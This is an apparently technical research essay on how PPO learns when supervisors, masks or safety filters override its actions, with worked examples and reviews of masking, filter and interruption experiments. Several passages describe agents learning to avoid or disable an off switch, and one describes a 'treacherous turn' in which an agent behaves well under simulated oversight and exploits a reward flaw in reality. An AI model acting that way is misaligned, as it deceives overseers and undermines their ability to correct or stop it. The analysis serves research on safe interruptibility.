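*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proves that treating the filter as part of the environment gives the same updates as treating it as part of the policy, when the critic estimates state values and the advantages come from GAE. The proofs cover plain policy gradients without PPO's modifications. The argument should also apply to PPO as long as its ratio uses the sampled action in both cases, since the same numbers then enter the same formula.

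Filters cause another problem, which Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. If a filter caps a motor command at 1.0, commands of 1.2 and 3.0 have the same result and the same advantage, so the advantages don't push the policy from 3.0 back toward the safe range. A common remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the squared size of the correction. With a factor of 0.1, the penalty is 0.004 for a command of 1.2 and 0.4 for a command of 3.0. The penalty also gives the agent an incentive to avoid corrections that would not otherwise have lowered its reward.

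The code may record the executed action with the policy's own probability for it, even when an overseer chose the action. Suppose the policy gives an action a probability of 0.02, but an overseer's overrides mean that it is executed 30% of the time. The correct starting ratio is 0.02/0.30 = 0.067, but PPO computes 0.02/0.02 = 1, which gives the action 15 times too much weight.

If the action gives a reward of 0 and the only alternative gives 10, PPO's average gradient on the action's log-odds is −2.1, while the correct gradient is −0.196. The correct gradient shrinks to zero as the policy chooses the action less often, but PPO's stays at −2.1 for as long as the overseer keeps executing the action 30% of the time. The reused batch in the left-or-right example had a similar error, which a fresh batch fixed. Here every fresh batch contains the same error, and clipping only limits how far the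 policy moves in each iteration.

When the overseer takes a good action, such as braking in time, the same error makes PPO train the policy to imitate the overseer. Some designers may want that, but PPO is then treating the overseer's actions as if the policy had chosen them.

At the gate, the result depends on where the policy starts. The push on each action's score is proportional to how often it was executed times its advantage:

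| Probability of the detour | Push toward continuing | Push toward the detour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 × 4.0 = 1.00 | 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 × 3.2 = 0.16 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |

Below a detour probability of 5/6, PPO moves toward continuing, and above it toward the detour.

If the rollout records the executed action with its true probability, the ratio starts at 0.067 for the overseer's action and at 0.98/0.70 = 1.4 for the alternative. Both are outside the usual clip range of 0.8 to 1.2. If the overseer's action is the worse one, it has a negative advantage and a low ratio, while the alternative has a positive advantage and a high ratio. Clipping removes the gradient in both cases, so the policy learns nothing in that state. If the overseer's action is the better one, both samples keep their gradients. Clipping therefore lets these samples move the policy toward the executed behaviour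 but not away from it.

At the gate, "continue" starts with a ratio of 2 and a positive advantage, so clipping removes its gradient and PPO learns to take the detour. Hilton and colleagues' decoupled objective would keep the correct weight and clip relative to a recent policy instead. PPO would then compare 10 with 7 and learn to continue, as empirical Sarsa does. Later interventions would still affect what PPO learns, because the ratio for one step doesn't reweight the steps after it.

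The true probability is often unavailable. A human supervisor doesn't supply one, and Gros and colleagues point out that a filter maps many sampled actions to single points at the edge of the safe set, where an ordinary probability density doesn't exist. Masking, which removes forbidden actions before the policy samples, is easier because the probabilities are known, but the code also has to apply the mask to the new policy. In the earlier example, where a constraint raised an action's probability from 0.5 to 0.625, leaving the mask off the new policy would start every allowed action at a ratio of 0.8, the edge of the clip range.

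**Leaving the overridden step out of the policy's loss** removes only that step's own gradient. GAE still passes the step's reward back to earlier steps, so the override still counts against choosing route A. At the gate, the only attempts to continue that remain in the loss are the successful ones, each worth 10, so PPO learns to continue.

If the programmer drops the step from the critic's loss too, the critic is trained only on those successes and estimates the gate's value as 10 for a policy that always continues. With λ = 0.95, the estimated return of route A is still 5.25, because the estimate depends mostly on the real rewards. With λ = 0 it would be 10, and the agent would choose A. Deleting the interrupted trips would remove their lower returns from the estimate at any λ and risk the bias that Orseau and Armstrong warned about.

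The table assumes that the critic trains on every step:

| Record of the overridden step | Choice of route | Choice at the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Intended action | B | Detour |
| Executed action, policy's own probability | B | Depends on the starting policy |
| Executed action, true probability, ordinary clipping | B | Detour |
| Executed action, true probability, decoupled clipping | B | Continue |
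| Step dropped from the policy's loss | B | Continue |

The gate is worth between 5 and 7 in every row, less than route B's 8. PPO therefore learns to take route B and avoid the supervisor in every case, although the record changes what PPO does when it meets the supervisor.

### Endings and cut-offs

An interruption often ends the recording because someone stops the robot, carries it back and starts a new episode. The programmer then has to decide whether to treat the interruption as a true ending or a cut-off. If it is a true ending, the future has zero value and the critic's target for the last step is just the last reward, r. If it is a cut-off, the target also includes the critic's discounted estimate of future rewards, giving r + γV(s′).

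In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) studied this choice for time limits. They argue that when the limit exists only to make training convenient, the algorithm should use the critic's estimate of the return after the cutoff, and they extend this to any early ending that isn't part of the task.

For interruptions, the choice can reverse what PPO learns. In a simplified version of the warehouse example, the robot gets a reward of 0.6 per step inside and 1 per step outside, with a discount factor of 0.99. Each step outside has a 1% chance of an interruption that ends the episode.

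| Treatment of the interruption | Value of working inside | Value of working outside | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| True ending | 60 | 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 50 | Inside |
| Cut-off with the critic's estimate | 60 | 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 | Outside |

With the cut-off, PPO estimates the value of working outside as if nobody ever interrupted the robot, which is what Orseau and Armstrong wanted from a safely interruptible agent. This works only if the recording stops at the interruption, because any zero rewards recorded while the robot stands idle enter the advantages as usual.

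Pardo and colleagues tested both treatments with PPO on Hopper and Walker2d, using ten random seeds. Training episodes lasted 300 steps, and test episodes could last up to a million. PPO did significantly better when it filled in the critic's estimate. On Hopper, an agent trained on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps, or two hours. These results show that the flag matters for PPO, but they don't test whether PPO avoids interruptions, because an agent can't avoid a time limit.

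Pardo and colleagues point out that the method needs reliable estimates. The critic can't provide them for places that a supervisor never lets the agent explore, such as the staircase in the previous section.

### Supervisors who examine the whole policy

So far, the chance of an override has depended only on the state and the sampled action. A supervisor might instead inspect the policy, for example by stepping in whenever the policy gives a dangerous action a probability above 10%, even if the sampled action is safe.

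The policy gradient then lacks a term. Its derivation dropped the environment's terms because they don't contain the parameters θ. But if the supervisor reacts to the policy, the chance of reaching the next state does depend on θ, and the full gradient includes

∇log P_θ(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

PPO has no such term, even at its first, strictly on-policy step, so it adjusts the policy as if the supervisor's current behaviour were fixed. The proof by Gros and colleagues shares this limit because it holds only if the filter's own objective doesn't depend on the policy's parameters.

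An example is the simulated-oversight task that Langlois and Everitt used. The agent chooses between doing a job for real and doing it in simulation, and the environment reverses the choice 10% of the time. In either place it can complete the job properly or exploit a flaw in the reward:

| Place | Complete | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0 | 1 |
| Reality | 2 | 3 |

A supervisor simulates the agent's policy before letting the agent act for real. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real job, which carries a penalty of 3.

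Let x be the probability of exploiting in simulation, and suppose the agent always chooses reality and exploits there. Its average reward is 0.9(3 − 6x) + 0.1x, so raising x lowers the reward at a rate of 5.3. But PPO's gradient on x is +0.1, the opposite sign, because it reflects only the 1 extra reward for exploiting rather than completing in the 10% of episodes that end up in simulation. As x rises, more real jobs are aborted. Once x passes 3/7, simulation looks like the better choice, and PPO should end up training the agent to choose it and exploit there, for an average reward of about 0.6.

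In the actual experiment, empirical Sarsa learned that policy. The evolution strategy, which uses only total reward, learned to behave well in simulation and exploit the flaw in reality, which earns 2.7 on average. Langlois and Everitt describe this as a kind of "treacherous turn", in which an agent cooperates when watched so it can do as it likes later. PPO's gradient doesn't directly reward that deception. However, choosing among many PPO runs by their total reward could bring the incentive back, because it is also a search for high reward.

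The missing term may also partly explain why REINFORCE failed to maximize reward in the earlier three-action experiment, but it doesn't by itself explain the policy REINFORCE learned there.

Research on performative reinforcement learning, in which the environment reacts to the policy, makes the distinction precise. A performatively stable policy is optimal for the environment it brings about. A performatively optimal policy earns the most reward once the environment's reaction is included. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy under certain assumptions. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) emphasizes that a stable policy can fall short of the optimal one by a fixed amount, and estimates the full gradient by testing slightly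 changed policies. Neither paper analyses PPO, but PPO's cycle of collecting data, improving the policy against the current environment and collecting again closely resembles repeated retraining.

Value-based methods have a similar limit. Bell and colleagues, cited in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), showed that value-based agents can converge only to a policy that is a best response to the environment it creates, even if a different policy is optimal.

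### What reuse adds

None of these predictions depends on how many gradient steps PPO takes per batch. An A2C agent, which takes one, would count later interventions in the same way. Reusing rollouts affects how quickly and accurately PPO adapts.

During an iteration, the advantages reflect how often the supervisor stepped in under the old policy. Suppose the policy learns in that iteration to take the detour at the gate. Route A becomes more valuable, but its advantage doesn't change until the next batch. Clipping adds another delay, as in the two-route example. Smaller updates reduce the bias from reuse, so with small enough steps PPO should respond to interventions as A2C would.

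Older data would be a bigger problem. Pardo and colleagues note that the states in which an agent meets a time limit change with its behaviour, so past transitions go out of date. In their example, Q-learning with a replay buffer, mishandled time limits did more damage as the buffer grew. PPO discards its data after each iteration, so this effect is short-lived.

**A slow critic** can cause longer delays. Suppose a supervisor starts blocking a gate that the agent reaches 50 steps after choosing its route, and the average reward there falls from 9 to 4.5. With a discount of 0.99 per step, this lowers the value of the route by 2.7. But with λ = 0.95, the TD error at the gate has a weight of only 0.047 in the advantage of the original choice, so that advantage falls by 0.2 at first, or 8% of the full effect. The rest appears only as the critic learns lower values for the states along the route.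 If the critic fitted its targets perfectly in every iteration, the advantage would reflect 54% of the effect in the third iteration and 90% in the fifth. A real critic would take longer, and the agent keeps walking toward the gate until the critic catches up.

**Many epochs** help the critic catch up, but they also train the policy repeatedly on the same few interventions. If the supervisor happened to step in on 8 of 10 trips instead of the usual 5, more epochs push the policy further in response to that chance result. The next batch can correct this if the policy still takes the route often enough for the batch to reflect the usual rate.

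Rare interventions are the hardest case. Suppose a trip along route A earns a reward of 10, but 1% of trips end in an intervention that brings the total to −500. Route A then averages 4.9, so route B, which earns 8, is better. The policy starts by choosing each route half the time, and a batch contains 20 trips along each. About 82% of batches contain no intervention, and in those batches A looks better than B.

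If PPO takes one small step per batch, the rare batches with an interruption offset the more common ones without, because a larger drop in reward produces a larger step. If PPO instead trains on each batch until clipping stops it, the size of the drop hardly matters. A batch without an interruption raises A's probability from 0.5 to about 0.6, and a batch with one lowers it to about 0.4, whether the interruption reduces the reward by 500 or 5,000. Batches without an interruption outnumber those with one by more than four to one, so the policy drifts toward A.

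In this example, the interruptions are in PPO's data and count in its advantages, yet PPO initially learns to favor A despite them. Clipping the rewards, an addition in OpenAI's standard code, could make this worse by shrinking the reward lost to an interruption before PPO calculates the advantages. Larger batches would help. With 1,000 trips along A, a batch would contain about ten interruptions on average and almost always at least one, so PPO would move toward B.

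## Experiments in which PPO's actions were changed during training

The closest experimental evidence on PPO and interventions comes from games that forbid some actions and from safety filters that override dangerous ones. These experiments mainly test what happens at the step where the action changes, and they show that the result depends heavily on what the code records. They provide much less evidence on whether PPO learns to avoid a supervisor in advance.

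### Masking invalid actions in a strategy game

In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) trained PPO on μRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. The agent earns a point when its worker harvests a resource and another when the worker brings it back to base. An episode lasts at most 200 steps. At each step the agent picks the map cell of the unit to command, then the details of the command. Usually only two cells contain a unit it can use, so a randomly picked cell is valid 12.5% of the time on a 4×4 map but only 0.35% of the time on a 24×24 map.

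A mask removes the invalid choices. The network gives every cell a score, and the code replaces the scores of invalid cells with a huge negative number before it converts the scores into probabilities. Huang and Ontañón compared two ways of training with a mask:

- Full masking uses the masked probabilities for both sampling and the update.
- Sampling-only masking, which they call naive, samples from the masked probabilities but computes the update from the unmasked ones.

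They proved that full masking follows a correct policy gradient. In any state, the mask either leaves an action's score unchanged or replaces it with a constant, so the masked policy is still a differentiable function of the network's parameters. It is also the policy that collected the data, so the first gradient step of each iteration is on-policy, as in ordinary PPO.

With sampling-only masking, even the first gradient step is off-policy, because the masked policy collects the data but the gradient is computed for the unmasked policy. On the largest map, an untrained network gives each cell a probability of 1/576, but the mask raises the probability of each of the two valid cells to 1/2. The correct starting ratio of unmasked to masked probability for either cell is therefore 1/288, or about 0.0035. Collecting a fresh batch doesn't remove the mismatch, because the masked policy collects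 that batch too.

Huang and Ontañón give a small example with four equally likely actions, one of them invalid. Suppose the agent samples a valid action and receives a reward of 1. The table shows how the policy gradient changes each score:

| Action | Full masking | Sampling-only masking |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled action | +0.67 | +0.75 |
| Each of the other two valid actions | −0.33 | −0.25 |
| Invalid action | 0 | −0.25 |

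Sampling-only masking lowers the score of the invalid action, even though the agent learned nothing about it.

This mismatch does less damage than one might expect from the ratio of 0.0035. If the code leaves the mask out of the stored probabilities too, PPO's ratio starts at 1. The average gradient of PPO's objective with respect to an invalid action's score is then minus that action's probability times the average advantage of the executed actions. If the advantages are exact, their average is zero, so the gradients on the invalid action's score cancel and the first step has the same average direction under both kinds of masking. In a real batch, errors in the advantages keep these gradients from cancelling completely.

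Another problem arises in later update steps. Suppose two valid actions each have an unmasked probability of 0.1, and a few updates raise both to 0.2 at the expense of invalid actions. With the mask on, the agent still picks each valid action half the time, but both unmasked probability ratios are now 2, far outside the clipping range.

### Slower learning on larger maps

Huang and Ontañón trained four agents per setting for 500,000 steps, with ten passes over each batch. They counted the task as solved when the average return over ten episodes reached 40.

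| Map | Full masking: return | Full masking: share of training needed to solve | Sampling-only masking: return | Sampling-only masking: share of training needed to solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.0 | 8.67% | 59.6 | 11.74% |
| 10×10 | 40.0 | 11.13% | 40.0 | 13.97% |
| 16×16 | 40.0 | 11.47% | 40.0 | 30.59% |
| 24×24 | 40.0 | 18.38% | 38.5 | 49.14% |

Sampling-only masking learned more slowly on every map, and the gap was widest on the two largest. Its final return was about the same, except on the smallest map, where it was higher because the agent learned to cross the map and harvest extra resources there. With four runs per setting, the evidence is stronger for slower learning than for a worse final policy.

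The KL divergence between successive policies was also much higher with sampling-only masking than in any other experiment. Huang and Ontañón took this as a warning that the method might fail on harder tasks. But part of the divergence may not reflect a change in behaviour. In the example where the probabilities of both valid actions rose from 0.1 to 0.2, the unmasked policies diverge by 0.09 even though the masked policies are identical. If the code instead compared masked probabilities with unmasked ones, the divergence would already be large before the first gradient step.

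Huang and Ontañón also trained PPO without a mask. The game discarded invalid actions, and in some runs each one also brought a penalty of 0.01, 0.1 or 1. This amounts to recording the intended action, which gives an unbiased gradient in theory. On the 4×4 map, the smallest penalty eventually worked as well as masking. On the larger maps, no unmasked version averaged a return above 1. The agent almost never reached a reward there, so the unbiased gradient was of little use. Without a penalty on the largest map, the agent still picked an invalid cell about 198 times per episode.

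### Removing the mask

A policy trained with a mask may depend on it. Huang and Ontañón tested the fully masked agents without the mask. The average return fell from 40 to 33.5 on the 4×4 map, 25.9 on the 10×10 map and about 17 on the two largest. On the 24×24 map, the agents chose an invalid cell about 150 times per episode.

Full masking gives the scores of invalid actions no gradient, so training never teaches the policy to avoid them. A safety filter that removes forbidden actions before the policy samples could have the same effect. The agent would behave well while the filter was running, but its behaviour in training would be poor evidence of what it would do without the filter.

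Agents trained with a mask don't always do something useful without it, although Huang and Ontañón emphasized that theirs did. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, trained PPO with three kinds of network on Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions. The masked agents had average returns between 30 and 46, but all three fell to −0.9 without the true masks.

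To fix this, Zabounidis and colleagues trained the network to predict which actions are valid while still applying the true mask, then used the predictions in place of the mask at test time. With their largest network, this raised the return from −0.9 to 43.2, close to the 43.9 of an agent that never used a mask.

### Blocked actions that become rare everywhere

The same study found that when PPO trains without a mask, it can learn to avoid useful actions that are valid in very few places. In Craftax, for example, the agent can descend only at a staircase. Trying to descend anywhere else wastes a step, so PPO makes that action less likely. Because the network uses the same parameters in every state, the action also becomes less likely at staircases the agent has not yet found.

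Zabounidis and colleagues proved a bound for a simplified network whose features don't change during training. If a policy starts with n equally likely actions, the probability of the blocked action in an unvisited state is at most

e^(−K) / n

where K is the sum of the downward pushes that carry over from the visited states. A push carries over when the network represents the two kinds of state in similar ways. The argument also requires the blocked action to be worse than the policy's average wherever the agent has tried it.

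In Craftax, the probability of descending at a staircase started at 1/43, or 0.023, and fell below 0.0001 within 50 million frames. By the formula, a drop that large requires a K of about 5.4. The probability stayed below 0.01 for over 100 million frames and recovered only once the agent reached staircases often enough to relearn the action's value. In MiniHack, a dungeon game, the probability of opening an adjacent door fell from 0.09 to below 0.001. With the mask on, both probabilities stayed between about 0.5 and 1.

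The delay had little effect on the largest network's final result. Its return on Craftax was 43.9 without a mask and 45.6 with one. The gap was larger for the simplest network, whose return was 26.9 without a mask and 30.4 with one.

These blocked actions are the closest experimental match to a supervisor cancelling a command while the rollout records the intended action. PPO learned to stop trying an action where it didn't work, as the previous section's analysis predicts for this kind of record. But it also stopped trying the action where it would have worked, which wouldn't happen if the policy were a table with a separate entry for each state. A robot that a supervisor often stops from moving fast near people might also become slow in an empty yard.

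### Safety filters on a pendulum and a quadrotor

The rules of a game determine which actions are valid, but a safety filter has to work this out from a model of the system. Krasowski and colleagues tested such filters on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum upright and keeping a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) hovering. They calculated a set of states from which the system can always stay safe. The filter accepts an action only if the action keeps the system inside that set under every disturbance the model allows.

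They compared three ways of dealing with unsafe actions:

- Replacement substitutes another safe action, either a random one or one from a backup controller.
- Projection substitutes the safe action closest to the intended one.
- Masking lets the policy choose only from safe actions. For continuous actions, they rescaled the policy's whole range to fit inside the safe range.

The experiments with replacement and projection also varied what the learner recorded. It stored the intended action, the intended action with a penalty for each intervention, or the executed action. In a fourth variant, it stored two transitions for each unsafe proposal, one with the executed action and one with the intended action and the penalty.

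The experiments included PPO with continuous and with discrete actions, and three off-policy algorithms that learn action values from a replay buffer: TD3, SAC and DQN (the neural-network version of Q-learning). Each setting had ten training runs. The table shows results on the quadrotor with random replacement. Each cell gives the reward, where closer to zero is better, and the share of steps on which the filter changed the action.

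| Recorded action | PPO, continuous | PPO, discrete | TD3 | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executed | −0.43, 86% | −0.42, 82% | −0.18, 7% | −0.15, 5% |
| Intended | −0.39, 23% | −0.13, 2% | −0.19, 12% | −0.15, 5% |
| Intended, with penalty | −0.28, 10% | −0.11, 0% | −0.21, 13% | −0.15, 5% |
| Both | −0.36, 41% | −0.38, 32% | −0.21, 6% | −0.16, 5% |

Whether the algorithm recorded the intended or the executed action made little difference for TD3, SAC and DQN, but a large difference for PPO. When PPO recorded the executed action, the trained policy still proposed an unsafe action on more than 80% of steps. With discrete actions, recording the intended action cut this to 2% and greatly improved the reward. With continuous actions, it cut interventions by almost three quarters but improved the reward only slightly.

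Krasowski and colleagues had expected this, since the filter's actions don't come from PPO's current policy. TD3, SAC and DQN are off-policy methods that learn the value of an action in a state, so they can learn from actions their current policy didn't choose. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend storing the executed action only with off-policy methods, and using the intended action with a penalty where possible. They warn that an agent could learn to exploit a badly designed penalty.

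### Why the same mismatch hurt more on the quadrotor

Sampling-only masking in μRTS also updated PPO with the executed action and the wrong probability, yet most of those agents learned good policies. How the two systems choose the executed action can explain the difference.

In both cases, a forbidden action never appears in the data as an executed action. If the advantages are exact, the average direct update to its score is therefore zero, and PPO gets no direct signal to stop proposing it. Its probability falls only as the scores of other actions rise. In μRTS, this is harmless while the mask is on, because the agent still chooses among valid actions according to the policy's scores. On the quadrotor, a random safe action replaces each unsafe proposal, so a policy that keeps making unsafe proposals has little control over the flight.

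Continuous actions add noise to the policy gradient. For a Gaussian policy, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the mean is proportional to the action's distance from the mean. For the same advantage, a random replacement three standard deviations from the mean therefore contributes three times as much gradient as one a single standard deviation away. This gradient pushes the mean toward the replacement if the advantage is positive and away from it if the advantage is negative.

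Projection keeps the executed action as close as possible to the intended one, but PPO still did badly when it recorded the executed action. On the pendulum, continuous PPO ended with a reward of −1.14 and interventions on 76% of steps, compared with −0.06 and no interventions when it recorded the intended action. On the quadrotor, PPO also did worse when it recorded the executed action, with both continuous actions (−0.44 against −0.31) and discrete ones (−0.44 against −0.34), although recording the executed action appeared to help projection on average across all five algorithms.

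Stale data can't account for these differences, since PPO used the same number of epochs whichever action it recorded. It took 120 gradient steps per iteration on the quadrotor and 2,560 on the pendulum, eight times as many as in the 2017 MuJoCo setting. PPO still learned to balance the pendulum when it recorded the intended action, so in these experiments recording the wrong action did far more harm than reusing rollouts heavily.

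### Did PPO learn to avoid the filter?

For discrete PPO on the quadrotor, the task's reward was enough to teach safe flight. Without any filter, it reached a reward of −0.11 and never violated the safety limits once trained. Its low intervention rate of 2% with the filter therefore doesn't show that it learned to avoid interventions.

The effect of the penalty is better evidence. With random replacement, it reduced interventions for continuous PPO from 23% to 10% of steps. When a backup controller took over after unsafe proposals, discrete PPO relied on it for 41% of steps without a penalty and 1% with one. All unsafe proposals in a state lead to the same backup action, so without a penalty the rewards don't show which of them is closer to being safe.

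This result fits the prediction that PPO, when it records the intended action, treats an intervention that lowers its reward as a consequence of its own behaviour. It doesn't test the more worrying version of that prediction, in which the policy learns to get around the filter. The quadrotor couldn't disable the filter or fly anywhere the filter didn't work, so it could avoid interventions only by flying safely, which is what the designers wanted.

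### Changing how a language model samples

Some interventions are meant to help the learner find useful data. *Optimizing What Policies Learn From* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, August 2026) introduced RAIL, a method for training language models to use tools. RAIL trains a separate controller to decide where in a rollout to branch, how many extra continuations to generate (4, 8 or 12) and how randomly to sample them. The policy learns with GRPO, a variant of PPO that has no critic.

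A higher sampling temperature makes unlikely words more common. Suppose the model gives two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1. At 2.5, the highest temperature RAIL uses, the second word's probability rises to 0.29, so the correct ratio for that word is 0.1/0.29 = 0.34. RAIL's ratio is 1 instead, because it calculates the word's probability under the ordinary policy for both halves of the ratio and takes one step per batch.

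Zhang and colleagues call the result an "approximate on-policy update". The current model generates the data and trains on them immediately, but the intervention changes how often each continuation appears. A full correction would have to account for the temperature, the choice of branching point and the rule used in some settings to exclude unlikely words. They left this correction out because the ratios for whole sequences could be very noisy or impossible to compute.

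RAIL nevertheless did better than ordinary GRPO with 32 rollouts per task on all four benchmarks, while using 11 to 13 rollouts on average. Its success rate was 33.3% against 27.5% on operating-system tasks and 45.9% against 41.7% on a shopping website. The benefit of an intervention can therefore outweigh the bias from leaving it uncorrected. The experiments don't include a corrected version, so we don't know how large the bias was. They also provide little evidence about interruptions, since RAIL chooses its interventions to make the data more informative, which isn't why a person uses an off switch.

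### The missing interruption experiment

A brief search found no experiment that trained PPO on an off-switch task with overridden actions, or on a self-damage task like the whisky one. Cullen and colleagues trained PPO on shutdown tasks, but nothing overrode its actions. The closest off-switch result is from Leike and colleagues, whose A2C agent learned to disable the switch. PPO with one step per batch is the same algorithm as A2C, so this is some evidence that PPO would also learn to disable it, though it doesn't show what effect clipping and many epochs would have.

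The masking and filter experiments can't settle this, because they don't give the agent a choice between a route with interventions and one without. They also use fixed rules that depend only on the current state and action, whereas a human supervisor might respond to the agent's past behaviour or change strategy during training.

The timing of interruptions would also matter. In *Enter the Matrix* (2017), an agent that learns action values can spend time walking to a button to disable it. When a person began using the button only after training, the agent never disabled it. Its total reward fell from 9,967 to 5,655 over 50 interruptions, and it returned to its goal each time. The agent had never lost reward because of the button during training, so according to its learned values, disabling it would only waste time. PPO should behave the same way, since its advantages come only from recorded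 rollouts. A test would therefore have to interrupt PPO during training.

The existing whisky task of Langlois and Everitt would work for PPO, because drinking mixes random moves into whatever policy the agent supplies. Their off-switch task could also be used as it is. Running PPO on both tasks with each way of recording the action, first with one epoch and then with ten, would separate the effect of how the action is recorded from the effect of stale data. Tasks with negative future rewards would also help because, as Leike and colleagues point out, an agent that expects to lose reward may try to get itself switched off.
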